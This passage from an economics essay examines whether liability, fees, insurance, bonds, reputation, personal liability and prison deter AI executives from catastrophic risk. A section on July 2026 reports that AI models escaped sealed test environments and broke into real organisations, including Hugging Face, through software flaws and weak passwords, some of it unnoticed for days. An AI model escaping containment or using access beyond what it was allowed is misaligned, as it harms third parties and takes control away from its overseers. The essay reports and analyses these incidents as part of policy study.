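Weil gives an example of such a risk in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*: a system with a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a million deaths. At $1 million a life, the expected harm is $8.3 billion, nearly all of it from extinction. If the system has a one-in-ten chance of causing a near miss that reaches court, the damages would have to be $83 billion for the company's expected payment to equal the expected harm. A founder who owns 1.4% of the company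 would bear about $1.2 billion of that judgment through the fall in the company's value. The board could also make such a judgment a reason to cancel unvested stock.

The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. The largest harm it can price equals the most a court can collect multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe. The table shows how many near misses the method requires.

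| Most that a court can collect | Near misses needed to price a $10tn pandemic | Near misses needed to price extinction at $1m a life |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn, roughly the largest current insurance policies | 1,000 | 820,000 |
| $1tn, the limit Weil's original paper assumed | 10 | 8,200 |
| $1.5tn, Anthropic's whole value | 7 | about 5,500 |

Pricing the pandemic looks possible for a company as valuable as Anthropic, but pricing extinction would require thousands of warnings. There might be none if an AI system behaves well until nobody can stop it. Weil acknowledged that if warnings turn out to be unlikely, governments may have to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs.

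American law also limits punitive damages. Courts usually reserve them for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the drug-trial patients received $50 million in compensation, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $450 million, about half a percent of the required $83 billion.

A jury would also have to estimate how close the system had come to catastrophe. Weil expects experts for each side to disagree, but thinks the errors are tolerable if juries do not consistently estimate too high or too low. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that such awards would vary so much that companies might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in better safety. The objection is strongest when near misses are rare, because a company that expects one trial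 in 20 years cannot count on the errors averaging out.

### A fee based on expert estimates

Trout proposed charging developers a fee before each large training run. A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate how likely they are. At $1 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected harm of $8.2 billion. If the fee equals that sum, a founder who owns 1.4% of the company bears about $115 million of it, without any change to the pay contract. Because the developer pays before anything goes wrong, the fee can discourage it from taking even a risk of extinction.

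Trout presented the scheme as government insurance for developers but noted that no government could pay for an existential disaster either. For extinction, the fee therefore works as a tax on risk rather than an insurance premium.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group expected 15% of the experts to choose "one in 1,000" and 30% did, those who chose it earn more. People usually take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so each expert expects their honest answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. Answering honestly is therefore the best strategy, provided that most of the others do too.

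AI companies would be among the respondents because they know things that outsiders do not, but they would want to report a low risk. Trout suggested ignoring a company's own answers when calculating its fee. Those answers could then affect only its rivals' fees, which removes the reason to understate the risk but may create one to exaggerate it. Trout also wanted most respondents to be independent experts.

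The method can make experts report their estimates honestly, but they could all share the same mistake, and nobody could use past extinctions to correct it. The fee is extremely sensitive to such mistakes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which more than 2,500 AI experts gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event. Spread evenly over a thousand training runs, that would mean a fee of $410 billion per run, which few companies could pay.

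Even an accurate fee could be too strict, because a company receives only part of the benefit it creates. If a release is worth $1 trillion to the world but adds $300 billion to the company's value, a fee equal to the whole expected harm would make the release unprofitable at an extinction risk above about one in 27,000, even though the benefit to the world exceeds the expected harm until the risk reaches one in 8,200. A subsidy could correct this, but the government would then have to estimate the benefit as well as the risk.

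Trout's fee would still be much better than the fee the United States once charged nuclear plants for government coverage. That fee depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators could not lower it by running the plant more carefully.

### Insurance premiums

An insurer loses money if it charges too little, so it has a direct reason to estimate risk well. If it charges $100 million a year for a policy that pays $10 billion after a large AI accident, it probably thinks the yearly chance of such an accident is below 1%. A board could award its chief executive less stock whenever that premium rises.

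An insurance premium reflects only the losses the insurer would pay. The insurer would charge the same for a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident as for a 1% chance of a $10 trillion one. If a safety measure turned every $10 trillion disaster into a $20 billion one, the premium would not fall. The board could use the premium to estimate how likely a large accident is, but would need another source for how bad it might be.

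The insurance market may also be too small to provide a useful price. Weil put the largest current policies at around $10 billion, less than 1% of Anthropic's value. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic had warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) described insurers as pulling back from AI risk.

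A legal requirement to buy insurance could create the missing market. In a later article, Trout recommended a requirement limited to catastrophic risks, with a single specialist insurer covering a few major developers. The insurer would ideally be a mutual, owned by its customers. Trout would forbid a company to rely on an insurer that it alone owns, since it would then be insuring itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk and so has a commercial interest in the idea, though the employer did not fund the research.

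*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) describes how such a mutual would set safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Members would have reason to inspect one another because they would share the cost of accidents. They also know more about frontier models than an ordinary insurer does. But they all gain from faster AI development, so they might agree on standards that are too low to protect everyone else.

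### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds let investors take on risks that are too large for insurers. Investors put money into a fund and receive high interest, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue similar bonds. The trigger could be a court judgment, a measurable event such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set limit, or total AI losses across the industry.

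The article assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is new and hard to judge, they would want to be paid 10% to 14% a year, enough to cover that 2% and add four to six times as much. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover.

A board could try to estimate the risk from the interest rate. If investors demand 12% and the article's range for the extra payment is right, they expect to lose between 1.7% and 2.4% a year. The extra payment on older catastrophe bonds was roughly two to five times the expected loss, which would imply an expected loss of between 2% and 4%. Despite this uncertainty, a board could still use the estimate to judge whether investors think its company is becoming more dangerous.

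The cost of the bonds alone would not restrain anyone. A founder who owns 1.4% of the company bears $140,000 of a $10 million annual payment. For the bond price to influence executives, the board would have to use it to calculate a much larger change in pay. For example, if the board inferred from the price that a $10 trillion pandemic had a 2% chance of happening each year, it would put the expected harm at $200 billion a year. But a much smaller accident might trigger the bond, and the board would have to guess how often such accidents become pandemics.

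AI Frontiers also proposes charging developers more if their safety practices score worse on an index based on the work of evaluators such as METR. This would give companies a continuing reason to improve. But the price would also depend partly on safety tests that METR's October review found inadequate. Investors could disagree with the index, which would be useful if they had enough access to judge for themselves.

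### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes making the other frontier AI companies pay whatever the company responsible for a disaster cannot. If Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion, caused a $10 trillion pandemic, its rivals would owe the remaining $8.5 trillion. SpaceX was worth about $1.9 trillion in August 2026, and Alphabet and Meta are worth trillions more, so the industry could cover far more of the harm than any single company. It might still fall well short, because a pandemic caused by AI would probably make every AI company's shares collapse.

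Each company's share of the bill would depend on how risky it is, and a board could cut executive pay when that share rises. But Friedman suggests basing the share on factors such as computing power, the size of the company's models and its revenue from AI, which mostly measure how big the company is. As with the old nuclear fee, an executive would get little credit for running the same business more safely.

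The companies' efforts to protect themselves could produce a better number to tie pay to. Friedman expects the scheme to give them a financial reason, which they mostly lack today, to inspect one another, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual insurer that charges riskier members more. To stop a company from casually passing the cost to the others, Friedman suggests making it spend everything it has before they pay, but also considers a lower threshold, since bankrupting a company could disrupt its safety work. All of this depends on courts first finding companies liable for the harm they cause.

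Shared liability could make executives less cautious in a race. Suppose the executive in the running example believes that if the company holds back, a rival will release a model with a 10% chance of causing the pandemic. If shared liability would cost the executive $10 billion in a pandemic caused by the rival, holding back carries an expected loss of $1 billion. This raises the risk the executive will accept in releasing the company's own model from 16.7% to 20%. Shared liability makes the executive more cautious only if the companies' inspections reduce the rival's risk enough to outweigh this effect.

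### Why markets cannot price extinction

Nobody could collect on insurance against human extinction, so a selfish buyer would pay nothing for it. The price of a bond that pays only if humanity survives is no more informative than the price of an ordinary bond, which also pays only if someone is alive to collect.

Suppose there is a chance e of extinction during the next year and a chance t of a smaller disaster that triggers a catastrophe bond. A safe bond pays interest r, and the catastrophe bond pays extra interest c but returns nothing if the smaller disaster happens. An investor who cares only about average returns will find the two equally attractive when

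(1 − e − t) × (1 + r + c) = (1 − e) × (1 + r)

If t is zero, c is also zero, however large e is. The investor demands no extra interest for the risk of extinction because extinction would make both bonds worthless. With r at 4% and t at 2%, raising the chance of extinction from zero to 10% increases c only from about 2.1% to 2.4%, because the smaller disaster becomes more likely in the cases where the investor survives.

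The same reasoning applies to an AI company's shares. An investor choosing between Anthropic and a supermarket chain has no financial reason to value Anthropic less because of a risk that would destroy both investments. Anthropic's share price could still fall if investors expected the danger to bring new regulation or drive away customers. The founders would then lose money, but their loss would reflect only the expected harm to the business and could be far too small for the risk.

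Extinction risk might raise interest rates, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. But expectations of rapid economic growth also raise interest rates, and a single rate for the whole economy cannot show which company is creating the danger. A market in bets paid upfront, like Caplan's with Yudkowsky, would not price the risk either. A pessimist could instead take out an ordinary loan, which nobody would repay after extinction, so competition among lenders would push the price of such bets down towards the usual interest rate.

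### Who estimates the risk

Tying executive pay to safety measurements works best for harm the company can afford to pay for, where accidents are frequent enough to show whether the measurements are any good. Tying pay to insurance premiums, bond prices and damages for near misses could also cover some catastrophes too large for the company to pay for, as long as courts still work and smaller accidents give some warning. For extinction, the only remaining option is a charge based on someone's estimate of the risk, which no market can test.

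The executive should not control the person who estimates the chance of extinction. If the board charges the executive that estimate multiplied by $41 trillion, as in the earlier example, lowering it by one in a million saves the executive $41 million. An assessor who works for the executive or hopes to be hired again would be under great pressure to find a slightly lower number.

METR's recent work shows how much independent assessment has advanced. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models available in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If executives' pay had been tied to that threshold, a great deal of money could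 have depended on this disagreement.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. It could have vetoed the October review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from it. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, but the removal leaves shareholders and the public unable to check the estimate. A board could get around this by hiring an assessor who sees everything and reports directly to the directors, without the chief executive's approval.

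Even with full access, the assessor might be very uncertain. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Suppose an assessor thinks the chance of extinction from a release is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10,000. The charge should be based on the average, about one in 20,000, which makes it roughly $2.1 billion. Almost all of that comes from the higher estimate, so the executive's pay would depend mainly on how much weight the assessor gave to the more alarming interpretation of the evidence.

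## Whether reputation deters what pay does not

Reputational damage doesn't require a contract, an assessor or a court. Customers can leave a company the day they hear bad news about it, and the public can despise its chief executive without anyone proving negligence. Someone who believes AI executives are already well restrained could therefore accept everything said so far about pay and still argue that pay was never their main restraint.

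This reply is most convincing for rich founders. A founder who has $19 billion of stock and has pledged to give most of it away may care much more about being admired than about another billion. Disgrace also avoids several weaknesses of pay contracts. It has no vesting date, so an executive who retires in 2030 can still be disgraced in 2040. A company can cover a founder's legal bills but not the loss of their reputation. A near miss can also damage a reputation years before any disaster.

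In the running example, an executive who stands to gain $5 billion or lose $25 billion will accept up to a 16.7% risk of disaster. Suppose being known for causing a $10 trillion pandemic would be as bad for this executive as losing another $25 billion. The total loss is then $50 billion, and the threshold falls to 9.1%, the same as society's. For a disaster of that size, a strong enough concern for reputation could deter the excessive risks that pay does not.

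Only the executive's personal reputation can deter what pay does not. The company's reputation is already part of its share price, so the $25 billion of stock includes it, and once the shares are worthless the company has no reputation left to lose.

### How the threat works

In 1981, the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler set out the basic theory of how reputation deters cheating. A company that customers trust can charge more and sell more, and it loses that advantage if it cheats them. It therefore behaves well as long as its future dealings are worth more than the gain from cheating now.

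Let v be the yearly profit that depends on trust and r the rate at which the company discounts the future, so that the trust is worth v/r today. Let d be the chance that misconduct comes to light and people trace it to the company, and s the share of the trust-based profit that the company then loses. The expected penalty is

d × s × v/r

If v is $10 billion and r is 10%, trust is worth $100 billion. With d at 50% and s at 30%, the expected penalty is $15 billion, so the company will not skip a safety programme to save $2 billion. If the people harmed are strangers and customers barely react, s might be only 1%. The expected penalty is then $500 million, which is less than the $2 billion the company would save by skipping the programme.

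The penalty also shrinks if the company expects to do little more ordinary business. If it expects only two more years of profit at $10 billion a year, worth about $17 billion today, the penalty falls from $15 billion to $2.6 billion. Short AI timelines can therefore weaken this incentive, as they can weaken deferred pay.

Personal disgrace also depends on blame. If criminals used an AI model to design a pathogen, investigators might never establish which company's model it was. An executive who expects a one-in-five chance of being blamed would count the $25 billion disgrace as $5 billion, and the threshold would rise from 9.1% to 14.3%.

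Fear of disgrace, like fear of losing money, cannot restrain an executive who does not see the danger, and the bank chiefs of 2008 may not have seen it.

### Harm to strangers and harm to customers

Researchers estimate reputational losses by measuring how far a company's market value falls when news of misconduct breaks, then subtracting the fines, damages and clean-up costs. If a company loses $100 million of market value and later pays $95 million in penalties and clean-up costs, at most $5 million of the loss is reputational.

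*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compares share price losses with legal penalties for companies that broke environmental laws. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with share price changes measured over the two days around the first press report and fines documented for 148 of the cases. Share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that the law, rather than loss of reputation, is mainly what disciplines polluters.

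Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result with the original data and then repeated the analysis with more recent violations. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the average reputational loss was again statistically indistinguishable from zero. This does not prove that the loss was zero. An earlier version of the original study, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, could explain very little of why some penalties were larger than others. If investors could not predict the penalties either, it is hard to measure precisely how much of the fall in share prices was due to reputation.

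Companies caught in fraud, by contrast, can lose far more from damaged reputation than from legal penalties. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misleading investors about their finances. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus 36 cents for expected legal penalties and $2.71 for lost reputation, more than seven times the legal amount.

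In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied companies that British financial authorities had penalised and found reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fines. The losses followed misconduct that hurt customers or investors, but not misconduct that hurt third parties.

The theory predicts this difference. An investor who learns that a company has lied about its profits has reason to stop trusting its accounts. But a factory that leaks solvent into a river still sells the same paint, so a customer gains nothing by going to the trouble of switching brands.

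Most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic, like the people living along the river, would have bought nothing from the company, so they would have no business to take away. The company's customers might be horrified, and some would leave, but the model would still write their software as well as before. The evidence from polluters is an imperfect guide, because none of those violations was remotely as bad as a pandemic. Public anger over a pandemic could destroy a company, but the damages would probably have bankrupted it by then.

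Wehrly's *CEJS Fellowship Summary* gives the standard rule that expected legal and reputational penalties should together equal the harm to society, so a smaller reputational penalty calls for a larger legal one.

### The agent break-ins of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. This was a partial test of reputation as a deterrent, because near misses like these are supposed to damage a company's reputation before a catastrophe occurs.

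In the first case, OpenAI was evaluating two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, when they escaped a sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

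Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, the earliest in April. It had asked its models to find a secret hidden on another machine as an exercise, and they got into real organisations' systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that two of the three organisations had not noticed. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September the two companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

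Businesses kept buying from both companies. The payments company Ramp tracks purchases by more than 70,000 American businesses. In May, 41% of them paid Anthropic and 39% paid OpenAI. In July, the shares were almost 44% and almost 40%, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*. Kharazian (2026), Ramp's economist, found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that they had reached 44.8% and 40.6% by October, and that spending on both companies was still rising.

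Spending shifted between the two companies, but in a direction that is hard to explain as punishment. The start-up OpenRouter analysed about 120,000 businesses that use one or both companies' tools and found that Anthropic's share of their combined spending fell from three quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the change to cost and to customers' wish to depend less on one supplier. Some customers also disliked the safety limits on Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

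OpenAI was the company gaining business, although its break-in was the more dramatic. Its annualised revenue rose 35% in the first part of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The main reason was the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. Kharazian singled out GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had broken into Hugging Face, as increasingly popular with developers.

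Even Hugging Face, the victim, was forgiving. Its head, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, though he found it "mind-blowing" that the models had carried out the hack on their own (Alspach 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*).

Investors were at least as willing to overlook the incidents. Less than four months after its disclosure, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day.

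Recruits may be the most important audience for a company's reputation, but there is little public evidence about them. A researcher with offers from several AI companies can turn down one that seems reckless without losing much, and can judge the danger better than most customers. If enough good researchers did this, it would quickly hurt the company.

The incidents may still have hurt the companies. Neither had publicly traded shares in July, so there is no two-day fall in price to measure. Their disclosures came within about ten days of each other, so neither company can be compared with a closest rival that had no incident. New models, a price war and government inquiries also affected sales and valuations over the same months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to unpopular models, rules about storing customers' data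 and strong competition.

These numbers could hide a fairly large effect. If the break-ins had lowered Anthropic's value by 5%, each founder would have lost about $950 million. But the shares fell below the offer price within a week of their strong first day, and by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Nobody could pick out a 5% effect from swings that large. The safest conclusion is that any reputational penalty mattered less to customers than price and quality did. The harm was also small, and a break-in that shut down hospitals might have produced a very different reaction.

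The incidents show how much reputation's deterrent effect depends on companies reporting on themselves. Two of Anthropic's three victims would apparently not have known about the break-ins if Anthropic had kept quiet. Suppose admitting a break-in costs a company $10 billion of business and getting caught hiding one costs $30 billion. If outsiders have a one-in-five chance of finding out, silence costs only $6 billion on average. A harsher public reaction to honest disclosures would make silence more tempting and give companies a reason not to search 141,000 test runs.

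### Safety as a selling point

A company that markets itself as safe has more to lose from a scandal, which is a reason to expect reputation to restrain Anthropic more than most companies. In its IPO filing, Anthropic presents safety as a commercial advantage and, on the cover, describes its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. Much of its business comes from large customers with a lot to protect. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000.

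These customers have good reason to pay for some kinds of safety. A bank that lets AI agents into its systems wants agents that don't delete records or leak passwords, and a supplier whose agents do will lose the bank's business. The July break-ins were partly a warning to such customers, since an agent that escapes a test environment might also misbehave inside a customer's network. But the bank gains almost nothing from paying extra for a model that is less useful to a terrorist elsewhere.

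Customers may even object to that kind of safety, because safeguards against misuse sometimes block legitimate work. In early September, a month after disclosing the break-ins, Anthropic announced that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its new Astra model might stop legitimate tasks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) treats Anthropic's changes as a commercially friendly step before its share sale. They could also reflect more accurate filters, which would help customers without making anyone less safe. OpenAI's caution may be a sign that concern for its reputation was deterring it from taking risks.

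A reputation for safety can also hurt a company politically. Anthropic warned investors that its position could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

Looking safe is also easier than being safe. After Anthropic changed one of its core safety principles, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accused the company of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety" that it was now dropping (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). That is a hostile reading, and Khlaaf also thinks Anthropic worries too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms. But buyers can't easily tell whether a company is safe or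 only looks safe when the danger has never happened. Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about catastrophe, thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### A name for being first

Executives can also win admiration by moving fast. Suppose being remembered as the person who built the first superhuman AI is worth $5 billion to the executive in the running example. The gain from a successful release then doubles to $10 billion. The threshold for the pandemic rises from 9.1% back to 16.7%, so fame worth a fifth as much as the $25 billion fear of disgrace cancels that fear's entire effect.

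Fame of this kind goes mainly to whoever finishes first, so it discourages caution. If a rival has a 10% chance each month of finishing first, a three-month delay for testing reduces the expected value of that fame to the executive by about $1.4 billion. Executives also have business reasons not to delay. In its filing, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research.

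The balance is worse for extinction. Nobody would be left to remember the executive, so disgrace adds nothing to the loss, but fame still adds to the gain if the gamble succeeds. An executive who values staying alive at $100 billion would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.8% for $5 billion, and up to 9.1% once the fame is included. A desire to be remembered well can therefore make a selfish executive more willing to risk extinction.

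Disapproval can still deter an executive if it comes before the release. Colleagues, friends and the press can think less of someone for taking a reckless gamble even if it turns out well, and the executive feels this while alive, much like a charge paid in advance. This is probably the best case for reputation as a restraint on extinction risk. But disapproval requires the people whose opinion the executive values to agree that the gamble is reckless. Informed people's estimates of the danger range from one in ten million a year to 90%, so an executive who wants to go ahead can easily find admirers who think the risk is tiny.

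## Whether unlimited liability or prison deters what pay does not

A court can punish an executive for a gamble that the executive's friends and admirers all thought was sensible. It can also take things that a pay contract doesn't put at risk, such as private savings and years of freedom. In 2026, American politicians and campaigners proposed both kinds of penalty for the people who run AI companies.

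### Bankers whose wives' money was at risk

Most modern companies have limited liability. If one goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose their investment, but its creditors usually cannot claim anything else the shareholders or managers own. Under unlimited liability, creditors can pursue the people behind the company for everything they own.

Some of the best evidence on personal liability comes from changes to marriage law in nineteenth-century New England. Under the common law, most of a bride's money and other movable property became her husband's, so his creditors could take it. The New England states then passed laws that kept a wife's property separate, which limited the liability of men who married afterwards. Suppose two bankers each had $10,000 and each married a woman with $10,000, one a year before the law and the other a year after. Creditors could take $20,000 from the first banker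 but only $10,000 from the second.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses these differences to compare New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. Managers who married after a law were probably younger, which might explain some of the recklessness, but age alone would not obviously produce that pattern. The researchers found no evidence that limiting liability increased investment in the surrounding counties, so the extra risk does not seem to have brought much local benefit.

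Evidence on shareholders supports the same conclusion. Many American banks once had double liability. A shareholder whose shares had a face value of $100 could lose them and then owe the bank's creditors up to another $100. By 1930 the federal government and 34 states required double liability or something stricter, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*. Colorado had triple liability and California unlimited liability, while ten states had ordinary limited liability.

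In *Shareholder liability and bank failure* (2021), Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with limited liability became distressed 29% more often than banks with stricter liability. The researchers concluded that differences between states in which kinds of bank chose state regulation did not explain the gap.

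A 29% difference is large enough to matter, but many banks with stricter liability still failed. Double liability may also have weakened monitoring by depositors, who had less reason to watch a bank if they expected its shareholders to cover their losses. And a banker's personal wealth could often cover a meaningful part of creditors' losses, while an executive's wealth is much less likely to do the same after an AI disaster.

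### Unlimited liability for AI developers

A 2026 proposal would let a legislature designate an AI developer an "unlimited liability corporation" for its past conduct. Anyone suing the company could then pursue the personal assets of its chief executive, finance chief and other decision-makers. The designation would destroy the company, so it would be a last resort. The main hope was that executives would worry about it in advance.

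In the United States, such a law would probably be unconstitutional, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that declare a particular person or group guilty and punish them without a trial. A general law that made every frontier developer an unlimited company from the start would avoid this problem. Britain already lets people form unlimited companies, but their shareholders must pay the company's debts when it closes. A similar rule for AI developers could ruin people who owned only a few shares, while a reckless chief executive who owned none would owe nothing.

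The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) targets managers instead. The institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, wrote it as a model bill for American states. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, however careful they had been. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

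The bill defines a developer to include anyone who controls the company through day-to-day authority over how it builds, tests or releases its models. That would probably cover a chief executive such as Dario Amodei. It would not cover passive investors, or board members who leave daily management to others. Victims could collect the whole sum from any liable developer, who could then seek contributions from the others.

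Personal liability works well when the people behind a company are richer than the company and can pay for harm that it can't. Suppose a start-up has $10 million in assets and its founders have another $500 million. For $5 million, they could remove a 10% chance of doing $300 million of damage. With limited liability, the precaution would save the company only $1 million in expected losses, so the founders have a financial reason to skip it. With unlimited liability, it would save $30 million in expected losses, so they would take it.

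Unlimited liability also deters executives who have already sold stock. Suppose the executive in the running example has sold half the stock and invested the proceeds elsewhere. Under limited liability, the potential gain and loss both halve, so the risk threshold stays at 16.7%. Under unlimited liability, the potential gain falls to $2.5 billion but the executive can still lose all $25 billion, so the threshold falls to 9.1%, which is also society's threshold for the $10 trillion pandemic.

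Unlimited liability has less effect on an executive whose wealth is nearly all in the company, because a disaster would make the stock worthless anyway. It would also add little to the compensation available. If a pandemic caused $10 trillion of harm and Anthropic could pay $1.5 trillion, the company would cover 15%. If all seven founders also handed over the $280 million in cash that each took from the public offering, they would add about $2 billion and raise the share covered to 15.02%.

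Losing their last $280 million could still matter a great deal to an executive. One who values each doubling of wealth equally and expects to keep that $280 million has a threshold of 3.9%. If bankruptcy would leave them with $1 million, the threshold falls to about 1.8%. It cannot fall much further, because nobody can lose more than they own, and after an extinction no creditor would be left to collect.

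The model bill would let victims sue up to six years after they discovered an injury. For harm that stays hidden, this is much better than a four-year deferral of pay. But the bill's special rule for released model weights covers only harm within five years of the release, which would weaken it in practice. If misuse is equally likely in any year and occurs on average 20 years after release, that rule would cover about 22% of disasters.

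The bill also voids any contract that makes someone "other than a frontier AI developer" cover a developer's liability. The company is a developer, so it could apparently still promise to pay its chief executive's share. Read literally, the clause would also void the company's liability insurance. A state that wanted managers to bear the loss would need to forbid the company from reimbursing them and decide separately whether to allow insurance.

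### What prison adds to a fine

An executive must serve a prison sentence personally, because neither the company nor an insurer can take it on. Prison is also a threat to a founder who has promised to give a fortune away and would hardly notice a fine.

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of criminal deterrence in 1968. A person weighs the gain from a crime against the expected sanction:

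expected sanction = probability of conviction × severity of the punishment

A 50% chance of two years in prison and a 5% chance of 20 years both come to one expected year. Catching people is expensive, so a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more heavily. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence. He also preferred fines wherever offenders could pay them, because a fine only transfers money, while prison takes up the prisoner's time and guards must be paid.

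Shavell, who analysed the judgment-proof problem, worked out in 1985 when prison is worth its cost. The case for it is strongest when offenders can't pay an adequate fine, they are likely to escape punishment, they gain a lot from the act, and the act is likely to do great harm. Most of these conditions fit a reckless AI release. The executive is rich, but a fine that matched the harm would be far larger than any fortune.

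Suppose 20 years in prison would be as bad for the executive in the running example as losing another $50 billion. If a disaster led to conviction half the time, the expected loss from a disaster would rise from $25 billion to $50 billion, and the threshold would fall from 16.7% to 9.1%. The threat of prison could then deter the executive from risking a $10 trillion pandemic, which pay cannot do. If the chance of conviction were only one in five, the threshold would be 12.5%, which is still too high.

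Prison is also a limited penalty. The executive described earlier values staying alive at $100 billion. If life in prison is no worse than death, even certain conviction cannot push the executive's threshold below 4.8%. Society's threshold is about 1% for a pandemic that costs $100 trillion.

### Punishing the harm or punishing the act

Criminal law can punish people for the harm they cause or for doing something dangerous. A driver can be convicted for killing a pedestrian. Driving drunk is a crime even if the driver gets home safely, so the police can arrest a drunk driver before anyone is hurt.

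Prison can deter an executive from risking extinction if the law punishes the AI release itself, because the executive can then be imprisoned in every case where the world survives. That prospect makes a successful release less attractive, as a charge paid in advance would. A law that punishes a release only after it has killed people adds nothing if everyone dies, because no court would be left to enforce it.

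The table gives the executive's risk threshold under each kind of law, with 20 years in prison again worth $50 billion. The extinction columns use the $100 billion value for staying alive.

| Chance of conviction | Pandemic, punishment only after the harm | Extinction, punishment only after the harm | Extinction, punishment for the release itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
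| 5% | 15.4% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 8% | 14.7% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 0% |

With a 10% chance of conviction, the expected sanction for an illegal release is $5 billion, which cancels the whole gain. The executive then has no selfish reason to go ahead, whether the risk of extinction is one in ten or one in a billion.

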